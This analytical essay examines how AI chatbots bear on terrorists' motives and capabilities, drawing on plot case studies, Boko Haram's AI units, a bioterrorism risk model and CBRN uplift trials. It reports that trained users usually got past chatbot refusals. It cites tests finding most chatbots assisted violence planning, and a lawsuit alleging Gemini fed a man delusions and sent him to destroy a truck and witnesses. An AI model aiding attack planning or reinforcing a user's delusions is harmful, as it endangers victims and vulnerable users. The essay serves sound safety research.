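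Eleven plots in 22 months is about six a year. The European Union alone had 45 terrorist attacks and plots in 2025, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Known AI-assisted plots are therefore a small minority of all plots, although police may not always look for chatbot use or disclose it.

The table lists some of the reported cases, including one from India. Several of the claims about AI are allegations that no court has tested.

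| Date | Place | Alleged use of AI | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Las Vegas | Research on explosives | A vehicle exploded outside a hotel |
| May 2025 | Palm Springs, California | Research on explosives | A bomb damaged a fertility clinic |
| May 2025 | Pirkkala, Finland | Help writing a manifesto | A 16-year-old stabbed three girls at school |
| June 2025 | Long Island, New York | Help making seven explosive devices | Police arrested the suspect |
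| November 2025 | New Delhi | Research on bomb-making | An explosion killed people at the Red Fort |
| August 2026 | Montreal | Planning a school attack | Police arrested a teenager |

Four of these six cases involved explosives, compared with 11 of the 45 in the European Union, where stabbing was the most common method. Someone planning to build a bomb has more to ask a chatbot than someone planning a stabbing. But journalists may also be more likely to report chatbot use when a case involves a bomb, and six cases are too few to tell.

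Two of the suspects are teenagers, as we would expect even if AI had no special appeal to the young. A third of the terrorism suspects arrested in the European Union in 2025 were under 18, according to Fortune's *A third of EU terror suspects arrested last year were under 18* (2026), so the same proportion among suspects in twelve AI-assisted plots would only match the usual share. Euronews (2026) reports that young people and minors accounted for 42% of terrorism investigations in Europe and North America that year, three times as many as in 2021.

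### Las Vegas and Palm Springs

On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a 37-year-old US Army special forces soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before it exploded. The blast injured seven people. In notes that police found on his phone, he called the attack a "wake up call" for a country he thought was collapsing. He also wrote about comrades he had lost and people he had killed. He had a political complaint and serious personal distress, but also a job and a respected career.

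Police said Livelsberger had used ChatGPT to look for information about explosives. Its developer, OpenAI, said the chatbot had given him only publicly available information, along with warnings. As a special forces soldier, he probably knew more about weapons than most people, so he is less likely to have depended on a chatbot.

The Palm Springs bomber, Guy Edward Bartkus, was 25 and thought it wrong to bring people into the world without their consent. He died in the explosion, which injured four others. *Beyond Misuse* (Veilleux-Lepage, 2026) reports that, according to federal investigators, Bartkus and a second suspect had researched explosives with an AI chat program. Prosecutors accused the second man, who shared Bartkus's beliefs, of supplying him with explosive materials, which a chatbot could not have done. The second man died in custody before a trial.

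Neither man fits an explanation based on poverty. Livelsberger's anger at the state of his country is a grievance in the ordinary sense. Bartkus objected to human birth in general, not to how anyone had treated him.

### Whether the chatbots helped

Veilleux-Lepage thinks it is unclear whether AI gave these attackers abilities they wouldn't otherwise have had or was just another research tool. Foiled plots are especially hard to judge because nobody finds out whether the device would have worked.

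Tests of chatbots show that attackers can often get answers. In a 2026 report that Veilleux-Lepage cites, the Center for Countering Digital Hate found that eight in ten leading chatbots typically assisted users who were planning violence, and that nine in ten failed to reliably discourage them. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works with technology companies, put terrorism-related requests to 27 models, and ICCT reports that a third gave answers that the testers judged helpful to terrorists. The results may differ because the testers chose different models and requests. Whether a useful answer gives an attacker uplift depends on what the attacker could have found without AI.

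The number of reported cases is also a poor measure of AI's effect. *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) describes a sharp rise that year, but chatbot use was rising across the whole population. According to a Pew survey that Veilleux-Lepage cites, 34% of American adults had used ChatGPT by 2025, about twice the share in 2023. If chatbot use grew at the same rate among attackers, the number who had used one would have roughly doubled too, even if none of them became more dangerous.

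For the same reason, knowing that someone uses a chatbot is almost no help in judging whether they are dangerous. More than a billion people worldwide use AI. In the invented country of ten million adults, 2.8 in a million attempt an attack each year. If 34% of adults there used ChatGPT, including every attacker, a user's chance of attempting an attack that year would still be only about 8 in a million.

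The questions people ask a chatbot are better evidence of intent than the fact that they use one, but crime writers and chemistry students also ask about explosives. To judge how strong that evidence is, researchers would need to know how many people asked similar questions and took no steps toward an attack. Police files can't provide that number because they start with a suspect. AI developers are better placed to estimate it because they also have the conversations of people the police never noticed.

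It would also be useful to compare plotters who used AI with similar plotters who didn't. VOX-Pol's *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (2026) compares how four categories of threat actor exploit AI tools. To find out whether AI made plots more likely to succeed, researchers would also have to follow plots that didn't involve it.

The cell behind the New Delhi explosion was aligned with al-Qaeda and had researched bomb-making with ChatGPT, according to *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026). Al-Qaeda's followers built bombs for decades before chatbots existed, so the deaths in New Delhi don't by themselves show that the cell needed ChatGPT.

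### Boko Haram's AI units

The most detailed evidence about an organised group comes from northeast Nigeria, one of the country's poorest regions. For a study published in July 2026, Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge carried out 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram's two main factions, one of which is aligned with Islamic State. The former members said both factions had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other models to design explosive devices, identify captured weapons, plan raids and work out afterwards what had gone wrong. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* describes the study in detail.

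The factions set up dedicated AI units, which had between five and 20 members according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. These units managed accounts and paid subscriptions, questioned the models and passed the answers to commanders. eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* reports that foreign jihadists came to the camps to teach selected leaders, and that one former fighter described a lesson with a projector and a big screen. The models sometimes refused to help, but the former members said that trained users usually got what they wanted.

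Ordinary fighters generally had no access. They passed their questions up to a commander or to the AI unit, and someone else typed them in.

This matters for the role of deprivation because Boko Haram recruits differ from the educated militants of Hamas and Hezbollah. Anneli Botha and Mahdi Abdile interviewed 119 former members in an earlier study for the Network for Religious and Traditional Peacemakers. More than half hadn't finished secondary school, and the most prominent reasons for joining were revenge, the need for respect and a wish to belong to a group. These reasons fit both a grievance explanation and Kruglanski's theory that people turn to extremism in order to matter. The schooling figure is harder to interpret, since many people in the region who never joined also left school early.

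Within the group, however, people's roles depended on their schooling. Former members told researchers that people with a Western education ran the laptops and repaired the phones, while those with little or no schooling held the lowest ranks and were more likely to go into combat, according to The Conversation's *Boko Haram and western education*. So hardship may have helped Boko Haram recruit, but its most deprived members were probably the least likely to use a chatbot. As in Aum Shinrikyo, the anger and the skill could come from different people.

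Juelich didn't measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, and she doesn't claim that any attack would have been impossible without it. Her interviewees described practical gains, such as more powerful bombs. They included mid-level commanders and technical specialists, according to ADF Magazine, so they had probably seen more of this work than most members. But they were speaking from memory, and people who are enthusiastic about a tool tend to give it credit. One former fighter said that the group had sent 200 men into battle and lost 60, and had then learned from AI to send as few as 20. The group might have learned to send fewer men from those losses, even without AI.

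Some of the advice went badly wrong. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* describes a faction that used AI to copy a motorcycle stunt from a film so that its fighters could jump over trenches. Eighteen men died in training, and eight made the jump.

Some former members said that the group had considered mass-casualty weapons. Its use of AI has remained conventional, but Juelich sees their enthusiasm as a warning that terrorists might ask AI for help with chemical or biological weapons. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* says that AI is making existing kinds of violence more efficient, which seems right for now. The factions were at war with the Nigerian state long before chatbots existed, so AI can't explain why they fight.

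### Grievances against AI

AI could also affect the attempt rate by giving people new reasons to be angry. Veilleux-Lepage, a terrorism researcher at the Royal Military College of Canada, thinks that studies of terrorists' use of AI have neglected this possibility. He describes three sources of grievance:

- the economy, where AI may take people's jobs while the profits go to a few companies and the costs of data centres fall on their neighbours
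- the state, which may use AI for surveillance and war or fail to regulate it
- personal life, where AI may isolate people or harm them directly

Veilleux-Lepage thinks these share an "accountability gap". Suppose a program wrongly cancels a woman's disability benefit. The official who bought the program never saw her file, and the engineers who wrote it have never heard of her. She has been seriously harmed, but she can't find anyone who decided to harm her. He argues that people in this position may direct their anger at a visible target, such as a chief executive or a data centre.

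The accountability gap could instead make violence less likely in some cases, because a grievance requires someone to blame and people who can't find anyone may give up. Veilleux-Lepage himself notes that researchers who study political violence consider a named target one of the main things that turn discontent into action. He doesn't test his theory on data that could settle the question.

He also argues that AI is spreading faster than courts, regulators and retraining schemes can respond, so people may conclude that peaceful complaint is useless. The example of the Luddites makes this plausible. These English textile workers had no legal means of protecting their trade, and they destroyed nearly 1,000 knitting frames in the first three months of their campaign in 1811. HSToday's *Violence Against AI Has Started, and It is Following a Familiar Pattern* makes the same comparison with the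 Industrial Revolution.

Three incidents in April 2026 are the closest thing to current evidence. Veilleux-Lepage wrote before any court had tested the allegations.

In San Francisco, 20-year-old Daniel Moreno-Gama allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and then threatened to burn down the company's headquarters. Investigators said he was carrying a list of AI executives, board members and investors with their home addresses. He had written that the race to build advanced AI would likely end in human extinction.

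In Indianapolis, someone fired 13 rounds into the home of Ron Gibson, a city councilman who had supported a data centre in his district, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Residents had been protesting about the project's effects on the environment and the neighbourhood.

In Ontario, California, a warehouse worker named Chamel Abdulkarim allegedly started a fire that caused an estimated $500 million in damage. Veilleux-Lepage includes the case because automation threatens warehouse jobs, but Abdulkarim complained about his pay and didn't mention AI.

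None of these incidents involved anyone known to have lost a job to AI, so they are not evidence that mass unemployment from AI would lead to violence. Moreno-Gama's alleged motive was fear of a future catastrophe, which has little to do with personal deprivation.

Opinion polls don't supply the missing evidence. Veilleux-Lepage cites an NBC poll from March 2026 in which AI's net favourability was −44 among adults aged 18 to 34 and +2 among men over 50. He thinks the difference tracks exposure to job loss, but young adults and older men differ in many other ways.

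The most serious objection is the base rate, which Veilleux-Lepage raises himself. Hundreds of millions of people have the worries he describes, and fewer than a handful of alleged attackers have acted on them. Even five attackers among 300 million worried people would be one in 60 million. He answers that grievance is necessary for such violence but not sufficient. That may be true, but it doesn't help anyone predict who will attack. He also warns that treating critics of AI as potential extremists could convince them that peaceful opposition is pointless.

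The alleged attackers used petrol, a gun and fire. Their targets were connected with technology, or at least with large companies, but they didn't misuse any advanced technology. Grievances about AI could raise the danger from biological weapons or cyberattacks only if people with suitable skills or access came to share them. Veilleux-Lepage considers one such group, AI researchers who come to believe they have helped build something catastrophic, but he knows of no case in which one of them planned violence.

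### Chatbots that feed a resentment

A chatbot might also change what its user wants. HSToday's *When AI Disruption Meets Radicalization* argues that many people who lose work to AI will blame immigrants, the government or some other familiar enemy, then talk through their anger with a chatbot. On this view, the chatbot may strengthen a grievance they already have, because leading models affirm what users tell them more often than other people do.

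The family of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, alleges in a lawsuit that Google's chatbot, Gemini, sent him to Miami International Airport in late September 2025 to destroy a truck and any witnesses. The New Republic's *How AI Chatbots Are Supercharging Digital Radicalization* describes him as a seemingly well-adjusted man who worked in his father's business. In August he was using Gemini for travel plans and writing. According to the lawsuit, it later professed to love him and convinced him that federal agents were watching him. No truck appeared at the airport, and he took his own life soon afterwards.

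Google said that the conversations were part of a long role-play and that its models aren't perfect. The lawsuit gives one side of a dispute, and Gavalas can't say what he believed or whether he was already unwell. The family's lawyer told reporters that Gavalas was going through a difficult divorce when he turned to Gemini, so he had a known hardship. But if the lawsuit is right, his grievance against federal agents came from the chatbot.

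Other evidence suggests that such crises happen but doesn't show how often they lead to violence. In a New York Times investigation that Veilleux-Lepage cites, more than 30 of over 100 therapists and psychiatrists reported cases of psychosis, suicidal thoughts or other crises that they linked to chatbots. One psychiatrist had evaluated two people in violent felony cases after chatbots reinforced their delusions. However, some people may talk to chatbots more because they are already becoming psychotic.

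Chatbots might also calm some people down, so their net effect could be to increase or reduce radicalisation. An earlier ICCT analysis argues that AI is good at both speeding up radicalisation and countering it, because it can tailor its arguments to one person.

*Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026) describes a benchmark that tests how 11 chatbots respond when a user brings them a grievance. It comes from the Christchurch Call Foundation, which grew out of the 2019 mosque shootings in New Zealand. ISD's *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (2026) recommends testing longer conversations that gradually escalate, which would come closer to what Gavalas's family describes. Such tests can show whether a chatbot encourages a simulated user. To find out whether real users become more violent, researchers would have to follow people who talk to chatbots about their resentments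 and compare them with equally resentful people who don't.

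## How AI threat models count motive

AI developers have to decide which attackers to guard against before they release a model. Many explain their choice in a frontier safety policy, a published set of rules for which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. These policies describe attackers by their skills and resources, and almost never by their motives or number. A few threat models estimate how often people would attempt an attack, and their results depend heavily on that estimate.

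### Attackers described by skill and money

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, collected the descriptions of attackers in the twelve frontier safety policies that developers had published by 21 April 2026. The table gives some of these descriptions.

| Developer | Attackers with CBRN weapons | Cyber attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | "a non-subject matter expert" | "a moderately skilled actor" |
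| Anthropic | From people with "basic technical backgrounds" to "well-resourced and -staffed threat actors" | – |
| Magic | "non-expert malicious actor or an expert" | A talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million |
| Meta | From "low and moderate skill actors" to "a group with extensive resources" | – |
| Microsoft | From people with a science education to people with a PhD | From "low-skilled" to "well-resourced and expert" |
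| Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia | – | – |

The only hints of motive in these threat models are words such as "malicious", "determined" and "terrorists". These words presuppose a wish to do harm but don't specify what kind. But a terrorist who wants publicity for a cause has much less use for a contagious virus than one who wants to kill most of humanity.

At least one developer has revised its policy since then. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Version 3.3 had already reworded one of the thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to company documents. The threshold had been about helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" and is now about whether a model could replace world-leading specialists in developing a novel weapon, a change Anthropic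 called a clarification. In March 2025, Anthropic had added a threshold about helping "moderately resourced state programs". None of these three wordings mentions motive, and the newest describes the model's abilities, not an attacker.

Zhang thinks vague labels such as "well-resourced" make safety tests hard to compare, and proposes describing every attacker by six attributes:

- skill with AI systems
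- prior knowledge of the field, such as microbiology
- organisation, from a lone person to a large institution
- equipment and facilities
- money
- time horizon, or how long the attacker pursues the goal

Each attribute has four or five levels. For money, they run from less than $1,000 to more than $10 million. Motive isn't one of the attributes because Zhang set out to classify "capacities" that would help someone do harm with AI.

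One of Zhang's worked examples describes a "radically motivated" person with graduate training in microbiology who works alone in a shared university laboratory. The profile records the training, the laboratory, the lack of money and a time horizon of one to six months, but not the radical motive. A microbiologist with the same resources who wanted to poison a colleague would have an identical profile. Time horizon is the closest attribute to motive, since only a committed person keeps going for months, but it doesn't show what the person is committed to.

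Leaving motive out of a test makes sense because researchers can't recruit biology students who want to start an epidemic. It makes less sense to leave motive out when judging how much the result matters. If a test shows that a model enables one science graduate in ten to make a dangerous virus, the danger still depends on how many graduates would try.

### From people who could to people who would

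Righetti's bioterrorism model includes that number. It covers individuals, and groups of up to five, who act without orders from an organisation and start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. The model multiplies six quantities:

- the number of people with a given education and enough money for the equipment
- the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory
- the share of those who would also succeed in the real world, where they might be caught
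- the attempt rate, or the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

Motive also affects laboratory success, because people who keep trying for longer are more likely to succeed.

Righetti estimates the first four quantities separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science or technology, and everyone else who could afford the equipment. He then imagines a future AI model that enables an extra 10% of the science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza within three months and also helps them plan an attack. The table shows his central estimates, with arrows where the AI model changes them. The last row is the product of the other four.

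| | Biology doctorates | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would also succeed in the real world | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Would try in a year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Attacks expected in a year | 0.006 → 0.012 | 0.002 → 0.044 | 0.001 → 0.013 |

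Without the AI model, 1% of the 20 million science graduates could make a virus, and 33% of those would succeed in the real world, which leaves 66,000 people. At 0.03 attempts per million people a year, they would carry out an attack about once every 500 years.

The three groups together make 0.0087 attacks a year. Righetti thinks about one attack in five would cause an epidemic, so the chance of an epidemic is about 0.17% a year. With the AI model, it rises to about 1.4%. Today about 70% of the risk comes from people with biology doctorates, although they are fewer than one in a thousand of the people counted. With AI, 63% comes from science graduates.

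Righetti's published figures are 0.15% without the AI model and 1.05% with it. He obtained them by drawing each quantity many times from a range of plausible values. The 90% range is 0.02% to 1.4% without the model and 0.15% to 12.75% with it. He assumes that an epidemic would kill about 2.5 million people, and his median estimates of annual deaths are 2,000 without the model and 14,000 with it. He also assumes that nobody adds safeguards to the model.

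The report's summary table wrongly describes the third quantity as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped". In the text, it is the share who succeed. If the table's label were right, the risk today would still be about 0.17%, but the risk with AI would be 2.4% instead of 1.4%. The main text also uses 26% instead of 33% for people without biology doctorates, which lowers the risk to 0.16% today and 1.1% with AI.

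### Four ways to estimate the attempt rate

Righetti counts someone as making an attempt if they spend at least a month trying to make a virus to use as a weapon. He used four methods to estimate how often this happens.

| Evidence | Attempts per million people in a year | How Righetti treats it |
|---|---|---|
| Past CBRN cases | 0.01 for science graduates | Rough estimate |
| Other rare violence | 0.1 | Rough estimate |
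| Extreme beliefs | 0.00002 to 0.01 | Probably too low |
| Survey of forecasters | 1 to 100 for biology doctorates, 0.01 to 100 for science graduates | Probably too high |

Righetti based the estimate from past cases on START's database, which lists 48 cases between 1993 and 2024 in which individuals pursued biological agents. Of these, 13 involved something other than a toxin. About half of the people whose education was known had a degree. That makes six or seven graduates in 30 years, out of about 21 million, or 0.01 per million a year. Most of these people probably didn't want to start an epidemic, but other attempts may never have come to light. Righetti assumes that these two errors roughly cancel out. His colleague Rose Hadshar looked at organisations that had pursued CBRN weapons and judged that about 2.5 cases since 1970 would have involved pandemic agents if these had been feasible,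 a rate of only about 0.002 per million.

Righetti looked at several rare violent crimes for comparison. Airline pilots deliberately crash their planes at a rate of about 0.3 per million pilots a year, and the United States has about 0.08 mass shootings per million adults a year. He thinks attempts to start an epidemic are at least ten times rarer than either, and that plots to assassinate American presidents are a closer match.

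The main text gives the rate of those plots as 32 per 400 million person-years (a person-year is one person living for one year), or about 0.1 per million, but the appendix gives it as one per 400 million. The appendix is right, and the main text's figure is about forty times too high. An average of 175 million American adults over nearly 80 years comes to about 14 billion person-years, and 32 plots in 14 billion person-years is 0.0023 per million.

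The third method starts with people's beliefs. Righetti used the size of online communities and other data to estimate that 0.05% to 0.5% of American adults hold apocalyptic, misanthropic or radical environmentalist views that might justify an epidemic. He then estimated how many hold extreme versions of these views and how many of those would act on them, based on jihadists, the far right and British climate protesters. Finally, he guessed that 10% to 50% of their attempts would involve a pandemic agent. The median result is one attempt by an American adult every ten years, or about 0.0005 per million a year. He expects this to be too low because it leaves out people without an ideology, such as someone with a private grudge.

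Righetti, Bridget Williams and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Respondents estimated what proportion of different groups of people would spend at least a month in 2026 trying to create an epidemic weapon that could kill more than 10,000 people. A typical answer for people with relevant expertise was one in 100,000, which would mean that one or two people with biology doctorates make an attempt each year. Two respondents gave answers equivalent to one in 1,000. Righetti suspects that some respondents misread the question.

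He gave more weight to past cases and other violence than to the survey. His rate for science graduates, 0.03 per million, is close to the geometric midpoint of 0.01 and 0.1. With the corrected figure for assassination plots, the midpoint would be 0.005. The appendix ends with an even lower rate of one in a billion, or 0.001 per million, which is a thirtieth of the rate in the model.

Another reason to doubt the higher rates is that they imply many more attempts than anyone has recorded. If they apply to everyone in the three groups, including people with no chance of success, about 2.6 people a year would make a serious attempt, or nearly 80 in 30 years. START's database has 13 cases from a similar period, so either most attempts leave no public record or the rates are too high.

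Secrecy could explain part of the gap. Only about eight ricin incidents have become public in the United States this century, but some specialists told Righetti they believed more than ten people a year intend to use it. That is at least thirty times the public rate. However, ricin is much easier to make than a virus, so the existence of many undetected would-be ricin poisoners wouldn't imply that many people are secretly trying to start epidemics.

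Six specialists and five superforecasters later reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. One specialist was Gary Ackerman, the first author of the University of Maryland study of chemical and biological adversaries. The reviewers' median estimate of the risk was 0.1% a year, rising to 0.6% with AI. This is weak confirmation, because they had already read Righetti's reasoning in a draft. The larger survey is a more independent check, since its respondents hadn't seen his estimates. On the closest comparable questions, their estimate of the risk rose from 0.3% to about 2%, though Righetti thinks those answers may include laboratory accidents.

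### When capability attracts attackers

Righetti's AI scenario changes both people's motivation and their capability. He doubles the attempt rate for everyone without a biology doctorate because more people might try if they knew AI had greatly improved their chances. The next table separates the two changes, using his central estimates.

| What the AI model changes | Chance of an epidemic in a year |
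|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.17% |
| Only the attempt rates | 0.23% |
| Only people's abilities | 0.81% |
| Both | 1.38% |

If attempt rates did not rise, the risk would increase by 0.64 percentage points instead of 1.20, so nearly half of the increase depends on the assumption that capability attracts more attackers. Doubling the attempt rates without improving anyone's abilities would add only about 0.05 points. The doubling adds much more risk when AI has already made the population far more capable.

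Righetti's intuition for the doubling is that someone who expects to work for a year with a 1% chance of success is less likely to start than someone who expects to work for three months with a 20% chance. Some historical evidence supports this. American warnings that biological weapons were easy to make helped draw al-Qaeda's attention to them, and some plotters who gave up on CBRN weapons planned conventional attacks instead. If difficulty deters people, making the weapons easier to build should lead some of them to try.

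But neither example shows how large the effect would be, and a factor of two is a guess. If attempts instead rose in proportion to each group's chance of success in the laboratory, the annual risk would be about 6.6%. The effect could also be smaller than Righetti assumes. AI may make bombs and shootings easier to plan too, so an attacker who wants quick results might be no more likely to choose a virus than before. People must also know that the AI model would help them, and many who want to do harm may misjudge what it can do.

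One reviewer expected attempts to increase in every group, most of all among science graduates. Another considered raising the attempt rate but decided that this would be "too speculative", and two others made similar comments.

### Whether to count motive at all

One argument for leaving motive out of safety decisions is that nobody can measure it well, so developers should plan for the worst plausible attacker. Developers can test whether a model helps biology students, but not how many of them would like to kill thousands of people. Righetti himself expects the attempt rate to be harder to pin down than the other quantities. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

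The argument is strongest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Their developers can't withdraw them or see who is using them, so one determined person is enough to cause harm, even years later.

However, developers who don't estimate motive still make assumptions about it. A policy focused on the risk of helping undergraduates makes sense partly because they far outnumber professors, but their number matters only if some small share of them would attack. Planning for the worst attacker also gives developers no guidance on when to stop adding restrictions, since such an attacker could misuse even a microbiology textbook. A cautious developer can still use an estimate by planning for the top of its range, which in Righetti's AI scenario is a 12.75% chance of an epidemic each year.

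Sceptics could argue that the danger is overblown because the motive is rare. A bomb takes far less work than a virus and is less likely to kill the attacker's own supporters. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards weapons that don't spread from person to person.

These are good reasons to think attempts are rare, but Righetti already assumes this in his model. Suppose all his attempt rates were thirty times too high, as the appendix implies for science graduates. The annual risk with AI would then be about 0.05%. At 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, that would still average more than 1,000 deaths a year. This is much lower than in his main results but not negligible, and the difference might change which safeguards are worthwhile.

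The attempt rate also varies, which is a reason to estimate it rather than assume that a few people will always try. Righetti's rate for biology doctorates is ten times his rate for science graduates. Violence also rises and falls over time. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s. A well-publicized virus attack might inspire others, as some mass shootings seem to. However, Covid-19 doesn't appear to have made al-Qaeda or Islamic State more interested in biological weapons.

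Developers can't predict when such a wave will come, but they can account for how long a model will be available. If a company can restrict its model next month, the current attempt rate may be a reasonable guide. A company that releases a model for anyone to download should consider the highest rate that might occur while people still use it.

### A model built for insurers

*Dark Speculation* proposes that one group of people write detailed accounts of possible AI catastrophes and another group, with experience in insurance, estimate how likely each one is and what it would cost. The two groups would work independently and repeat the exercise regularly, so that fewer catastrophes come as a surprise.

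The paper starts from a standard insurance model called a compound Poisson process. In its simplest form, catastrophes happen at random but at a constant average rate, and each causes a loss of random size. If one happens every 50 years on average and the average loss is $10 billion, the expected loss is $200 million a year.

This model has no separate term for motive, which is one of many things that affect how often catastrophes happen, along with the attackers' skills and luck. Someone who knew only the overall rate couldn't tell whether a better AI model had increased it by helping existing attackers or by attracting new ones. Righetti's model separates these effects, but only for one kind of attack, while *Dark Speculation* could cover attacks that nobody has yet put into a formula.

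A constant rate also rules out waves of copycat attacks, because it means that one catastrophe doesn't change the chance of the next. The paper later extends its framework to risks that change over time. To do that well for deliberate attacks, the framework would need some account of why people start or stop wanting to carry them out.

The written scenarios could include motive, but existing ones don't always do so. The paper begins with a scenario that the US government gave to insurers in 2024, in which a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. It specifies the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction, for insurers to use in estimating property damage, lost business and injuries to workers. It doesn't mention who planted the bomb or why. Insurers can estimate the cost of the damage without knowing that, but they would need to consider it to estimate how often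 such a bomb might go off.

### What grievance data could add

Righetti's reviewers disagreed about whether hardship and resentment raise or lower the attempt rate. One thought people with technical degrees were less likely to turn to violence because they were "probably more financially successful and also less prone to religious extremism". Three others made similar points, and two argued the opposite. Another reviewer thought cuts to American science funding might have increased the danger, which is an argument about professional grievance.

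Many Islamist militants have been engineers, which suggests that Righetti's single rate for science and technology graduates may miss big differences among them. But few of these engineers used their training for the cause, so this is weak evidence about who would try to make a virus.

Better data on grievance would also do little to narrow the estimate. Suppose that, as in the invented country, one science graduate in ten is deeply resentful and five times as likely as the others to attempt an attack. If the resentful share doubled to one in five, the average attempt rate would rise by about 29%, from 0.030 to 0.039 per million. Righetti's 90% range for that rate runs from 0.003 to 0.3, a factor of a hundred. Even a government that measured resentment perfectly wouldn't know whether to expect an attempt every few months or every few decades.

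Counting attempts would help much more. Among 20 million science graduates, a rate of 0.3 per million a year would produce about 60 serious attempts in ten years, including those that fail. A rate of 0.03 would produce six, and a rate of 0.003 would probably produce none. Police and intelligence agencies may already know enough about foiled and abandoned plots to rule out the highest rates. Righetti thinks governments with private information are in the best position to reduce the uncertainty. If they also recorded why each person had started an attempt, and asked the same questions of similar graduates who hadn't, they could begin to find out whether grievance makes a difference.

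## What uplift trials assume about the attacker

Righetti's AI scenario assumes a model that enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus. Developers can look for effects like this with uplift trials, which compare people who have an AI model with people who have only ordinary resources. Motive matters even though these trials measure ability, because success at something difficult depends partly on how long people keep trying. Volunteers have very different reasons to keep trying from those of someone who wants to start an epidemic.

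### How a trial works

Researchers recruit people with the same background as the attackers they are worried about, usually novices. They randomly assign each person to work with an AI model or with only the internet. Everyone attempts the same task, and graders score the results without knowing who had the AI. The difference between the groups' scores is the uplift. It can be negative, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term partly because the word implies an improvement.

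Random assignment should make the two groups in an uplift trial about equally talented and keen, but it can't make either group resemble real attackers. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers with experience of such trials. Researchers who study attackers have to recruit stand-ins such as students, whose motivations and incentives "differ systematically from those of real-world adversaries".

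### Three trials from 2026

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a study by Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley in which novices worked on difficult biology questions and coding problems at a computer. Those with AI models got about 17% right, compared with about 5% for those without, so the AI users were about three and a half times as accurate. The paper describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting all the help they could have.

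*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, with Righetti as a senior author), a trial in a real laboratory, found much less uplift. Novices attempted five tasks, three of which modelled the core of the work needed to make a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial would probably not have detected even a doubling of the odds. The AI group did get further through most of the steps. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

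Both trials used models from 2025, so neither shows how much today's models would help.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial, which Amazon ran. The researchers asked novices to write plans for CBRN attacks, which experts then graded. Some participants had an unreleased model from the start, some never had it, and others wrote a plan without it and then used it to improve the plan. The researchers found material uplift only for radiological weapons. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, and the model passed a second round of tests.

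| Trial | People | Time allowed | What kept people working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology problems on a computer | 57 | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | Hourly pay and no performance bonus, for most people on written tasks |
| Laboratory work | 153 | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks | Hourly pay and a completion bonus |
| Written attack plans | 527 | Six hours, plus four for those who revised their plans | Facilitators who checked in on them |

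### Where motive comes in

Participants paid by the hour earn the same whether or not they succeed. Zhang and colleagues saw this as an advantage because people without a performance bonus had little reason to cheat by secretly using AI. But they also had little reason to persist with a hard problem. A trial's rules can also limit motivated participants. Hong and colleagues didn't let participants study the tasks outside the sessions or ask anyone online for help, though a committed attacker could do both.

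In other ways the volunteers had it easier than an attacker would. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to obtain their own materials, and had nothing to hide from the police. They were probably also in a better state of mind than the many lone attackers who had been under chronic stress.

Amazon's trial used role-play to supply a motive. Each participant read roughly a page about an imaginary attacker's life, how he became radicalised and what he wanted. For three of the four types of weapon, he was an "incel", a man whose ideology centres on his lack of sexual relationships. The researchers thought this ideology didn't fit nuclear weapons, so for those they used a smuggler with apocalyptic beliefs. One of the researchers, Gary Ackerman, had complained in a 2014 study that research neglected the perpetrators.

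Reading a profile may affect how much risk a volunteer writes into a plan, but it is unlikely to make anyone work like a person with an obsession. Everyone planning the same type of attack read the same profile, so the trial can't show whether the profile made any difference.

Assumptions about motive also affected the scoring. Gupta and colleagues told technical graders not to mark a plan down just for being in brief notes, because a real attacker might have weeks or months to prepare. This is reasonable, but it means a plan written in six hours gets credit for patience that its writers had not shown.

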